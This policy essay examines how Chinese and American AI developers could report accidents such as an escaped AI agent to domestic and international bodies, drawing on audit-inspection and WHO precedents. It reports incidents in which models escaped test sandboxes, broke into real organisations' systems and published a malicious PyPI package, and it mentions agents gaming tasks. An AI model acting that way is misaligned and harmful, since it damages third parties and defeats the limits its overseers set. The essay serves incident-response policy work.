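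In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* came closer to the opposite result on incident reporting. It found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five American developers it assessed: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, it listed legal duties to report illegal content and misuse to the authorities, but neither duty specifically covers catastrophic accidents. It concluded that such rules give Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability on some indicators.

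Z.ai told the institute that it had an emergency plan with a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster, and a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies about particular risks. It also said it had held a live drill in the previous year. These self-reported measures include almost everything a firm would need to send an alert, except a contact abroad. OpenAI described a similar system of response leads and on-call staff.

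The American companies also promised to notify governments. Anthropic said it would tell a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than its basic safety level provided. Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with "appropriate government authorities" if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. The institute could not tell how American firms use the Frontier Model Forum's sharing arrangement.

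Habit helps to explain the difference between the two countries. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) cautioned that norms of self-governance and information-sharing are "far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture". A Chinese company might publish little because its managers expect to deal with officials, rather than because a lawyer has told them publication is illegal. Law and habit are hard to separate, since decades of reporting upwards would produce the same expectation.

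Chinese developers have become more open since the review of thirty firms. In September 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered the release of the model GLM-5.3, whose developer widened access in stages. In October it covered DeepSeek's methods for stopping AI agents from gaming their tasks, and limits on offensive hacking in the Kimi models. These are all precautions, which a company can describe without admitting that anything went wrong. Publishing them may make it easier to share test results in the fourth layer of an alert, but it does little to prepare a company to report an accident.

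### How Anthropic disclosed its 2026 incidents

The fullest example of an AI developer reporting its own accidents comes from the United States. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for anything similar. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. According to the test instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

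| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Earliest of the three incidents |
| July 23 | Anthropic starts its review, finds suspicious records and stops all cybersecurity tests |
| July 24 | It identifies all three incidents |
| July 27 | It notifies its testing partner and the three affected organisations |
| July 30 | It publishes its account |

The people affected therefore heard three days after Anthropic identified the incidents, but in some cases more than three months after the break-in. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and it was still trying to contact the third. The invented firm notices its agent's escape much sooner, after seven and a half hours.

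In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic later sent PyPI's staff "the relevant indicators", which closely resemble the second layer of the example alert. It did so without waiting for a treaty or an international body, as software firms usually do.

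The first search missed a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August while preparing records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, and disclosed it on September 9. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a wider search of 481 million records found no further cases.

Anthropic's July account mentions notices to its testing partner, the victims and the software library, but none to a government or an international body. The company may have informed officials privately. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, later covered the case in its incident monitor. The entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has a summary written by an AI system. The monitor could record the accident but could not warn anyone while it was happening.

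Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that on August 4 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during the institute's own test, in which the model had internet access by design. A government tester can therefore report on a foreign company's model, at least when the two countries are allies and the tester was present.

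The law is a poor explanation for most of these delays. American data and export rules would have allowed Anthropic to send the victims' names or the package's details abroad, though it may have owed the victims confidentiality. It lost months because nobody had noticed the break-ins. Once it noticed them, it told the people who could act on the information, and then the public. For Anthropic to have told an international body as well, that body would have needed a known contact and an obvious use for the information.

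OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to look for accidents it did not know about, a benefit that neither company's victims would have seen. A Chinese developer could have run the same search after reading either company's account.

### Reporting at home first

A developer in China must meet several domestic deadlines during an emergency. The table shows the deadlines the Beijing firm would face after discovering the escape at 09:40 on a Tuesday, if each duty covered its case.

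| Duty | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability rules (2021) | A flaw in a product the firm provides | Industry ministry | 09:40 on Thursday |
| Incident reporting measures (November 2025) | An incident that is at least "relatively major" | Local cyberspace office | 13:40 on Tuesday |
| The same measures, for an operator of critical infrastructure | As above | Sector regulator and police | 10:40 on Tuesday |
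| Generative AI measures (2023) | Illegal content or misuse by users | Competent authorities | Promptly |

According to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, the 2025 measures divide incidents into four levels of severity. An incident counts as "relatively major" if it causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). A firm can report through a hotline, a website, e-mail or WeChat, and must send a final analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident. Delays, omissions and false reports can bring penalties for the firm and individuals, while a prompt and open report may reduce or cancel a penalty.

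The measures appear to cover only incidents within China's borders, so an official could classify the example either way. China's cybersecurity standards body added guidance for emergencies at generative AI services in September 2025. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guidance ranks incidents by the importance of the service and its data, business losses and social harm. A firm that was unsure would probably report anyway, because it can benefit only by reporting early.

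Neither these duties nor their deadlines prevent the developer from sending its notice abroad at 09:50 and informing the cyberspace office at noon, but the incentives favour telling the home government first. Chinese law offers a firm leniency for telling its regulator quickly and nothing for telling a foreign body, and Alibaba's suspension showed that a ministry may penalise a firm for telling it late. Most managers would call the office first and wait to hear whether it objected to the foreign message.

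That wait could easily become an informal requirement to get permission. The official who answers the hotline may have no authority to approve a message abroad, and no reason to risk approving one. The developer could reduce this risk by telling the office that it is sending the notice, rather than asking for permission. This takes some nerve, particularly for a firm that depends on official goodwill, but it would be much easier if the ministry had agreed to the wording in advance.

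The home report also changes how foreigners read the alert. By Tuesday afternoon the duty officer at the receiving body must assume that Chinese officials have the firm's account, and perhaps the logs too, since the firm has a legal duty to assist the intelligence services. As Microsoft's decision shows, foreign companies may then withhold details that would help the Beijing developer stop the agent. An early home report therefore harms the exchange that follows more than it harms the outgoing notice.

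Reporting to the home government first could also help an alert reach other countries. Cary and Del Rosso note that CNCERT/CC has incident-response agreements with 31 other countries, though it doesn't publish a list. If Brazil were one of them, its emergency team might hear from CNCERT/CC before any new international body. Someone who thinks governments should send alerts could reasonably start from these agreements, but the ten industrial flaws published in 2022 are a reason to ask first how much CNCERT/CC passes on.

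### How an AI accident differs from a software flaw

China's tolerance of reports to Microsoft and Apache is weak evidence of how officials would treat a Chinese company that had embarrassed the country by accident. An engineer who reports a flaw is usually reporting someone else's mistake and may get public credit and a payment, while a developer that reports an escaped agent admits its own mistake and can expect lawsuits. Log4j also did not involve a Chinese system attacking a foreign hospital, so nobody had to persuade the German government that the Chinese government was innocent.

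There is also very little evidence of enforcement. When Scott and colleagues wrote in 2022, Alibaba was the only documented case in which the ministry might have enforced the vulnerability rules. Warnings that officials blocked or managers chose not to send leave no public trace, so a short list of punishments does not show that firms feel free to speak. The lack of Chinese accident reports could mean that officials suppressed some, that companies had few to report, or that they did not detect their accidents, just as Anthropic did not know about its own break-ins until it looked for them.

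The software record is evidence against the strongest claim about rivalry, because Chinese researchers kept sending reports to American companies through years of tariffs and sanctions, and Chen warned Apache when relations between the two countries were poor. They knew whom to write to, the recipient could fix the problem, and Chinese law expressly let them contact it. An AI developer has the same advantages when it tells the maker of the server program about the flaw, but not when it tells an international body that its agent is loose.

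## Which receiving body rival governments might accept

There is no obvious body yet to receive a report that an AI agent has escaped, and the two governments whose firms are most likely to send one disagree about who should host such a body. Both would want it to be neutral. A lawyer with an hour to decide would have to judge neutrality by checking where the body is based, who funds and staffs it, who its members are, whether its archives have legal immunity, and who controls what it passes on.

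### Six features a lawyer can check

A receiving body's legal seat determines which country's courts and export rules bind it, even if its staff take no side between rival governments. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a worldwide association of computer emergency teams, is incorporated in the United States. It suspended Huawei's membership after the United States put the company on the Entity List in 2019. Soon afterwards, the foundation behind RISC-V, an open chip design, moved its legal seat from the United States to Switzerland because members feared similar trouble.

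Whoever funds or staffs the body could put pressure on it. A Chinese lawyer would worry about American funding or American officials at the duty desk because of China's blocking statute, and an American lawyer would worry about Chinese duty officers because of export controls.

If a firm's home government has joined the receiving body, the firm can argue that the government has already accepted contact with that body, although joining doesn't amount to permission for any particular message. The drawback of membership is that each member state may also read the messages the body receives.

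Immunity of archives matters even for the first layer of the example alert. In that notice of only a few lines, the firm admits that its agent broke into a hospital, and the hospital's lawyers would want to obtain it. Onward sharing is the easiest feature for the body to change. Written rules that keep alerts from prosecutors, and descriptions of flaws from firms on the Entity List, would resolve several of a lawyer's questions.

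### A United Nations office

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies. A scientific panel of 40 experts assesses existing research, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together once a year, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither takes alerts. The UN also has a small office for digital and emerging technologies in New York. Any of the three would need a new mandate and staff on duty at night before it could help the Beijing developer.

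The UN does better than any other candidate on most of the six features. It has 193 member states. The United States and China owe about 22% and 20% of its regular budget, so neither can plausibly say the other controls it. Its charter forbids staff to take instructions from any government. A 1946 treaty that both countries have joined makes its archives inviolable, which protects an alert from subpoenas but not from intelligence services.

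Under its health regulations, the World Health Organization, a UN agency, may assess outbreak reports from unofficial sources, but it must consult the country concerned and try to verify the reports before it acts. A similar rule for AI would let an international body accept the developer's notice and then give Beijing a chance to comment. If an AI agent were moving fast, the body would have to issue its warning before Beijing commented.

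Beijing favours the UN, but Washington does not. Asked in September whether the new channel with Washington meant a change in China's approach, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *China's Foreign Ministry on the China-US AI Dialogue Mechanism* (2026). In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. President Trump repeated the objection to global rules at the Shenzhen summit in November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

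A duty desk does not make rules, so an American diplomat could support one without contradicting the president. But the United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, and a lawyer for a San Francisco AI firm would have to consider that the country might leave an AI body too.

### The Shanghai organisation and the institutes' network

The World AI Cooperation Organization has 29 members and was founded in Shanghai in July 2026. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed it a year earlier. Chinese officials said at the time that it would promote cooperation on innovation, help countries that lag behind in AI, and coordinate governance. It has no publicly known alerting function.

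The Beijing developer would be most comfortable reporting to the Shanghai organisation. China proposed and hosts it, and an official would find it hard to call it a foreign police force. The San Francisco developer would count those same facts against it. The United States is not a member, and although the American rule on bulk data would allow a warning sent without payment, the firm's lawyers would be reluctant to send anything beyond the first two layers. Access to the organisation's files by Chinese officials is probably a greater worry than access by an American court, because the officials are much closer to them.

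The network of government AI institutes has nearly the opposite problem. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and a year later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten founding members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The institutes compare methods and test models together, so their staff could understand a report of an escaped agent better than most diplomats, but the network's mission does not include emergency alerts.

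The network also has no legal existence apart from its members. Sending it an alert means sending the alert to several national agencies, whose files have no immunity from their own courts. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls, so it is close to the worst possible recipient for the Beijing developer. Washington has been comfortable with the network. It hosted the launch and has remained a member under Trump. Chinese officials seem to have said little about the network directly, but Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026), insists that AI governance cannot become a closed club of a few technological powers. Cai adds that China would not accept being included in risk-assessment frameworks that the United States defines alone.

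The last candidate is a joint office of the two governments. It doesn't exist, so the table shows what its founders would have to decide.

| | UN office | World AI Cooperation Organization | Institutes' network | Joint US-China office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat | New York or Geneva | Shanghai | None of its own | To be agreed |
| Funding | Dues from all members | Unclear | Each institute's own government | Both governments |
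| Staff | International civil servants | Unclear | National officials | Officials of both governments |
| Members | 193 states | 29, with China and without the United States | Ten founders, with the United States and without China | Two |
| Immune archives | Yes, by treaty | Depends on its agreement with China | No | Only if the founding agreement grants it |
| Control over onward sharing | No rules for AI alerts | No known rules for AI alerts | Each institute decides | To be agreed |
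| AI alerting function | None | None known | None | A government channel, agreed in principle |

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Only the joint option has both governments' public support, and that support is for a line between them rather than an office. The talks that led to that support began at the Beijing summit of May 13 to 15. Guo announced on May 19 that the two presidents had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The announcement did not mention incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent talked instead about a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails while the two countries were competing.

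AI incidents became part of the talks in September. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on the 20th, and economic officials discussed early warnings of potential threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Lim and Kok describe the proposal as a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The example alert might not meet that threshold, since it involves a hospital group and a logistics company.

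Chinese officials were slow to confirm any of this. When a New York Times reporter asked on September 24 whether China had agreed to an emergency line, Guo referred the reporter to an earlier statement on the trade talks and to the responsible department, according to Yicai's *Have China and the US Agreed to an Emergency Hotline on AI Safety?* (2026). Two days later the channel appeared in the official list of results from Xi Jinping's state visit, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The list gives the channel one sentence and separately mentions a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

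Bessent said on November 10 that, besides setting up the alert channel, the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer contact to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, Xinhua's Russian service reported.

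After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent said one of the trip's main achievements was the leaders' agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) doesn't mention the incident channel. By early December, neither government appeared to have settled the questions about staffing and thresholds or announced that the channel was working. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

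The channel also grew out of trade negotiations, which is a drawback for an emergency line. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the September AI talks within the consultations on economic and trade issues. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the current trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027. If the same officials run both the trade talks and the emergency line, a dispute over tariffs or chips could leave nobody willing to answer a call.

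### The IAPS proposals for a bilateral line

Two proposals from the think tank IAPS show how the governments could fill in the missing details. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with technical support from CAISI. They sketch an "AI Risk Reduction Center" with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI. The State Department already hosts the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, through which Washington and Moscow exchange arms-control notices, and CAISI is the government's main contact with AI developers.

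For China, Karson and Koh would pair the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator, or let the regulator lead. According to Geopolitechs, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the 2024 AI dialogue, while the cyberspace regulator and the industry ministry played only supporting roles. A diplomat who receives a list of captured servers would still need to find an engineer, and the regulator has engineers. But the regulator is also a Party body under another name, so Karson and Koh advise that it take part in its state role.

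The voluntary messages would carry only facts about the incident, and the two sides would not use the line to assign blame, exchange intelligence or argue about AI policy. They could base a common form on existing work, such as the OECD's reporting framework. They would also exchange regular messages outside emergencies to keep operators in practice and to catch faults, since an operator who sends a weekly test is more likely to notice that a contact number has changed.

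Karson and Koh would exclude clearly adversarial incidents that someone attributes to a state. This keeps the engineers out of arguments they can't settle, but in the invented case, attribution is still unsettled on the first morning. If American officials decided at noon that the Chinese government had attacked the German hospital, they could declare the incident outside the channel's scope just when the developer's explanation was most useful. The word "clearly" should help, provided that both sides treat an unexplained incident as covered until they have the evidence.

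The preference for civilian hosts comes from the record of hotlines between militaries and between leaders, including the calls that went unanswered in 1999 and 2001. During the 2022 dispute over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, China never formally suspended the defence telephone link, but it cancelled several related military talks, which made the link practically unusable. Such lines usually fail while still formally open, so an agreement that only forbids either side to close the line would not address the usual problem. A duty to acknowledge each message within, say, 15 minutes would at least show when one side had stopped responding.

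Godek and Elmgren draw a more hopeful lesson from military contacts. They model their standing dialogue on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air, and argue that such talks last when meetings are regular and the scope is narrow. Participants in their dialogue would share information, arrange notification, agree on common definitions and review incidents afterwards. The precedent only partly supports them, because China cancelled the maritime talks, along with others, in August 2022, and they resumed only in April 2024. A forum that can be suspended for twenty months is still useful for definitions and reviews, but not for urgent alerts.

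The main objection to any direct line between two governments is still that it leaves out both the developer and the victims' countries. Cai's demand that AI governance include the Global South applies in practice to Brazil's emergency team, which needs the server addresses that morning.

Karson and Koh would still start with a line between the United States and China, partly because two parties are easier to coordinate. The two countries also lead in frontier AI, so the line would cover the developers whose accidents could matter most, and the plan leaves room for more countries to join later. These are good reasons to build this line first but weaker reasons to make it the only one, since the two governments could forward a list of captured servers to other countries' emergency teams without giving those countries a vote on how the line works.

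Firms could also report through their own governments. CAISI already deals with the large American developers, so the San Francisco firm could call its contacts there and ask them to send its notice over the line. The Beijing developer could do the same through the cyberspace regulator, to which it may have to report within four hours anyway. Either notice would then arrive as a government message, which might delay it and make the recipient more likely to doubt it.

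### Whether two linked bodies could exchange the first two layers

If no single body suits both governments, each could have its own, and the two bodies could exchange messages. Washington and Moscow have worked this way since the late 1980s, when they set up separate nuclear risk reduction centres that exchange notices in agreed formats. In 2013 they extended the arrangement to computer attacks. Their computer emergency teams were to exchange technical details of malicious software, which closely matches the second layer of the example alert. The nuclear centres were to carry urgent questions about incidents, which closely matches the first.

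Suppose the Shanghai organisation opened a duty desk and the institutes' network opened another in London. Each desk would agree to forward notices and protective indicators, unchanged and within 30 minutes, to the other desk and to its own members' emergency teams. At 09:50 the Beijing developer sends both layers to Shanghai. They reach London by 10:20, and the London desk forwards them to Germany's team because the EU belongs to the network.

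The arrangement would remove several legal doubts. The developer's message would stay in mainland China, so its lawyer would not have to decide whether London is a foreign authority. The Shanghai desk would make the transfer abroad, and China could approve all such transfers in the agreement that links the desks. In the other direction, the San Francisco developer would write only to London. It would know that London would forward the alert to Shanghai, but American export and data rules barely restrict these two layers.

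Beijing would also benefit. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* writes that Chinese officials worry about American firms developing powerful cyber tools, denying China access to them, and leaving Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. Indicators from an American accident would help protect those networks, even if China never saw the model. Washington would want the same indicators from Chinese accidents, particularly since Bessent says attackers are already using "dangerous" Chinese models.

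The relay between desks is the weak point, because an official in Shanghai could hold a message or delete a country from it, and someone in London could do the same to an American message. The receiving desk could send the firm a receipt containing the text that arrived. The firm would then know about any change, though if it were under orders to keep quiet, it could do little about it. Numbering the messages would let each desk notice a missing one, but only if the first desk had logged the alert before anyone intervened.

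These problems would undermine the notice more than the indicators, which defenders can test themselves. The notice would be only slightly more convincing than a statement from the home government, because it would have passed through an office in a city where that government has so much influence. It would still tell the German team whom to call, and could ease tension a little.

The link would be most likely to fail in a political crisis, as the older lines did. Technical staff may keep talking when presidents don't, and there is some evidence for this in the way Chinese researchers kept reporting flaws to American companies. But those researchers didn't need any government's cooperation, whereas either government could order its desk to stop forwarding reports.

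Third countries would remain a problem. Brazil is not among the network's founders, so unless it belongs to the Shanghai organisation, its emergency team would receive indicators only if someone thought to pass them on. This is easier to fix than the rivalry, because a desk can send indicators to teams that have no say in running it. Either desk could let any national emergency team subscribe, and Brazil's could subscribe to both.

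## How permission could be settled before an emergency

A duty desk in Shanghai or London would be of little use if a developer had to spend the first day of an accident asking for permission to write to it. Governments can give that permission in advance. In 2022, after refusing for more than a decade, China did so for records much more detailed than an alert.

### How American inspectors got access to Chinese audit records

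Foreign companies that sell shares in the United States must have their accounts audited, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors. The board works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for years it could not fully inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. China's securities law bars foreign regulators from investigating in China on their own and bars anyone from sending securities records abroad without official consent. In 2021 the PCAOB reported that Chinese authorities required a cooperative agreement before giving access, but repeatedly took positions that kept the two sides from completing one or fully carrying it out.

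The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 set a penalty for refusing inspections. If the board found three years in a row that a foreign government was obstructing it, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to ban trading in companies that used the uninspected auditors. The board made its first such findings against China and Hong Kong in 2021. About 200 companies were at risk of delisting, according to Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*. The law firm Orrick (2022) dates the softening of China's position to April 2022, when its securities regulator began helping with the board's document requests.

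The two sides signed a protocol on August 26, 2022. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists the board's three conditions. The board alone would choose which firms and audits to examine, its inspectors would see complete working papers and keep what they needed, and they could question anyone who had worked on the audits. More than 30 staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting KPMG's mainland firm and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. They examined eight audits of kinds that China had previously kept closed, such as audits of large state-owned enterprises. Chinese officials transferred the documents in two batches, on time and without redactions. On December 15 the board announced that it had complete access for the first time.

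China allowed this without repealing its ban. Officials used the ban's existing provision for consent, granting it in advance for a defined purpose. The securities regulator stayed involved by arranging for the witnesses to appear. Article 36 of the Data Security Law, which restricts disclosure to foreign law-enforcement bodies, also allows disclosure with approval, so an AI agreement could work the same way.

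The most sensitive companies may have avoided the test. Two weeks before the signing, five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their reasons remain disputed, but a government can more easily agree to give access to files if it can first remove some of them. China might similarly allow alerts about commercial models but exclude any model used for government work.

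The inspections were also slow for an emergency. The board submitted its list of witnesses on August 22 and finished taking testimony on November 11. A delay that long would be acceptable for studying the activity log in the example, but far too long for the addresses of captured servers.

### How much the access depends on the threat of delisting

The arrangement still works, though Washington has doubts about it. The board published its first inspection reports on Chinese firms in May 2023, and that November it imposed $7.9 million in fines on three firms and four individuals, according to PCAOB's *All International Updates*. In *Financial Statement Auditors*, a speech given during the fourth year of inspections, a PCAOB board member said that about 70 mainland companies had listed in the United States so far that year. Auditors based outside China had checked most of them, and the board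 planned to look closely at this.

In February 2026, SEC Chair Paul Atkins told senators that new board members would examine suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). The board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, made a first visit to China that October to watch inspections in Shanghai and meet senior financial officials in Beijing. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes the trip as part of an effort to sustain the agreement.

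American officials give the threat nearly all the credit. Erica Williams, the board's chair in 2022, said that access "was only possible because of the leverage Congress created", according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces 'complete access' to audit papers of Chinese firms*. The *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms* (2022) complained that compliance had taken more than 15 years and an act of Congress. Later that December, Congress increased the pressure by cutting the three years to two. The sequence of events supports the American officials' account, though they have a reason to praise their own law. Years of negotiation had produced no lasting access, and China agreed within two years of the act.

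A voluntary AI channel has no comparable threat behind it. No Chinese or American developer would lose access to a market if its own government forbade it to send an alert. Governments could create such a threat, for instance by closing their markets to models from countries that block alerts. But China would then have grounds to treat alerts as a response to foreign pressure, which its blocking statutes exist to resist.

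On the other hand, the channel would require much less than the board did. The board wanted to choose its own targets, copy their papers and punish the auditors. An alert is a page or two that the firm chooses to send to a body that cannot fine it. A smaller request may need less leverage, although nobody has tested this with China on any subject as sensitive as AI.

### How the World Health Organization handles unofficial reports

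The audit agreement shows how a government can let information out. An international body can also use other sources while still consulting the government concerned, as the World Health Organization (WHO) can under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states. In 2004, WHO's Western Pacific office set up a system in which one officer scanned the media every day for rumours of outbreaks, according to *Regional event-based surveillance in WHO's Western Pacific Region*. The 2005 revision of the regulations, which grew partly out of experience with SARS in 2003, authorised WHO to ask governments about unofficial reports.

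WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text. Under Article 9, WHO may consider reports from any source, such as a doctor or a newspaper. Before acting on a report, it must assess it, consult the state where the event is reportedly happening, and try to get verification. Article 10 gives that state 24 hours to reply or acknowledge the request and to provide whatever public health information it has. WHO must also offer to help assess the danger. If the state declines the offer and the risk is serious enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states. The 2024 amendments changed "may" to "should" in this provision.

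Every state must keep a national focal point that WHO can reach at all times, and WHO must keep its own contact points. The government therefore learns of the report early and can correct it, but it can't block WHO indefinitely by staying silent. Article 9 also requires states to tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, about certain risks they find outside their territory, such as an infected traveller. Under an equivalent rule for AI, Germany would have to report the attack on its hospital group even if the Beijing developer said nothing.

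*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) compares reporting systems in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. It recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports because each kind alone misses incidents.

The health system has a binding deadline for replies, but its record on speed is mixed. In *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)*, Li and Li (2019) searched more than 34,000 e-mails from WHO's Western Pacific contact point, covering about ten years. They found 13 formal requests for verification. Eight had evidence of a reply within 24 hours, and five did not. The sample is small, and WHO's country offices handled many other requests.

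States also have 48 hours to assess an event before the 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO starts, according to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*. A receiving body for AI would need to shorten these limits to minutes or an hour, and would have fewer ways to check a report than WHO does. *Global public health intelligence* reports that WHO has a presence in 147 countries, territories and areas, so its staff can often ask local contacts before they send a formal request.

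The worst failures happened in large emergencies. *International Health Regulations*, an encyclopedia article, cites a comparison of seven major reviews of the Ebola response, which found that poor compliance with the regulations was a major reason the response was slow. On January 1, 2020, WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. Chinese officials provided information on January 3, after the 24-hour limit, and WHO could not penalise China for the delay.

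The regulations also give little protection to the person who makes the report. WHO may keep a source confidential "only where it is duly justified", and Article 9 does not stop a government from punishing the source. In January 2020 the Chinese health authorities told laboratories not to publish findings on the new virus without permission. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, had sequenced its genome by January 5, and a colleague in Australia published it with Zhang's agreement on January 11. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the next day. An AI body with powers like WHO's could receive the Beijing developer's notice, but the developer would still need protection under Chinese law.

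Practice seems to help. WHO's Western Pacific office runs an exercise almost every year in which focal points handle an invented outbreak. Li and Li report that the office could reach 70% of them by e-mail in 2008 and over 95% from 2011. The number that completed a notification in the allotted time rose from five in 2011 to 21 in 2015, out of 27.

### A treaty clause that overrides domestic bars

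The strongest measure would be a clause in an international agreement allowing firms to send certain information to the receiving body despite any domestic law to the contrary. The clause would have to specify the information and the body. It would also have to forbid prosecution of the employee who sends the message, because espionage law applies to individuals as well as companies.

Some Chinese statutes already provide for permission by treaty. The Personal Information Protection Law, for example, allows transfers under the conditions set by treaties that China has joined. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, which would be hard to get. But export controls and the bulk-data rule are mostly regulations, so the executive could make an agreement with China and amend its own rules to match. The bulk-data rule already exempts transactions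 that an international agreement authorises.

Negotiations usually take years, though governments can act quickly after a disaster. They adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl. That convention obliges states to send warnings but gives plant operators no right to send them. A clause allowing AI firms to report emergencies themselves would go further, and both governments would probably demand an exception for national security.

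### A standing licence for listed fields

A standing licence would let named firms send specified data fields to a named recipient whenever an accident meets a set threshold. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* describes a short incident summary that could be the starting point for the list of fields. The summary includes the nature of the failure, whether the firm has contained it, its impact and any follow-up measures. The licence would also have to cover the protective indicators, because defenders can do little with a summary alone.

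No single office in China could issue this permission. The cyberspace regulator handles data exports, the commerce ministry handles technology, the industry ministry helps administer the rules on software flaws, and the Justice Ministry has a role in evidence sent to foreign authorities, so all four would have to approve the same list. In the United States, the Commerce Department could cover most of the fields by itself, and it could reuse wording from its existing exemptions for security work and technical standards.

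The bilateral proposal would cover accidents with losses above $200,000, while China's domestic duty to report starts at direct losses of about $700,000. A developer could therefore have permission to tell foreigners about an accident that it did not have to report at home. Chinese officials would probably object, and the easiest solution is to require developers to send them a copy of every licensed alert.

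### A government desk with a deadline

Officials who won't give up control in advance might accept a short period in which to object. The firm would send its message to a designated office in its own government, where officials would have to forward it or object within, say, an hour. If they did neither, the firm could send the message directly to the international body.

Both countries already have rules that treat official silence as permission. American companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust authorities and wait, usually 30 days, and may then go ahead unless the authorities have intervened. Under China's licensing law, a licence continues if the agency misses its deadline to decide on a renewal. The desk would need staff at night with the technical knowledge to judge a message and the authority to approve it. It should also have to put any objection in writing and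 name the field it objects to, so that an official worried about the description of a flaw does not hold up a telephone number.

### Inspection of sensitive logs inside the country

The full activity log could stay where it is, and foreign specialists could come to read it, as the American inspectors did with audit papers in Hong Kong. The home government and the receiving body would have to agree on who the specialists would be and what notes they could take away. The specialists could compare the log with the hospital's records and judge whether the escape was an accident.

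An inspector's visit would work better in Beijing than in San Francisco, because under the American rule on deemed exports, a German inspector in California might need the same licence as one in Germany. In China, officials would still have to confirm beforehand that the log contained no state secrets and that the engineers who explained it would not be charged with espionage.

### Release of indicators without their source

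Last, the receiving body could circulate the server addresses and file signatures without saying who supplied them. This would require a written rule on onward sharing, but no treaty or licence beyond what the firm needs to report to the body. The rule would have to be the opposite of the one in the health regulations, under which WHO normally tells states where a report came from.

Leaving out the source protects the firm from bad publicity and possibly from some lawsuits. It also makes the indicators less useful to a government that wants to blame China or the United States. However, defenders would have to rely on the body's checks rather than the firm's reputation, and a specialist could sometimes guess the source from the technical details.

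The devices differ in what they cover and in how easily a government could undo them.

| Device | Layers it frees | Who could revoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty clause | Notice, indicators, and as much of the cause as the negotiators list | Either state, often with a year's notice, or at once under a security exception |
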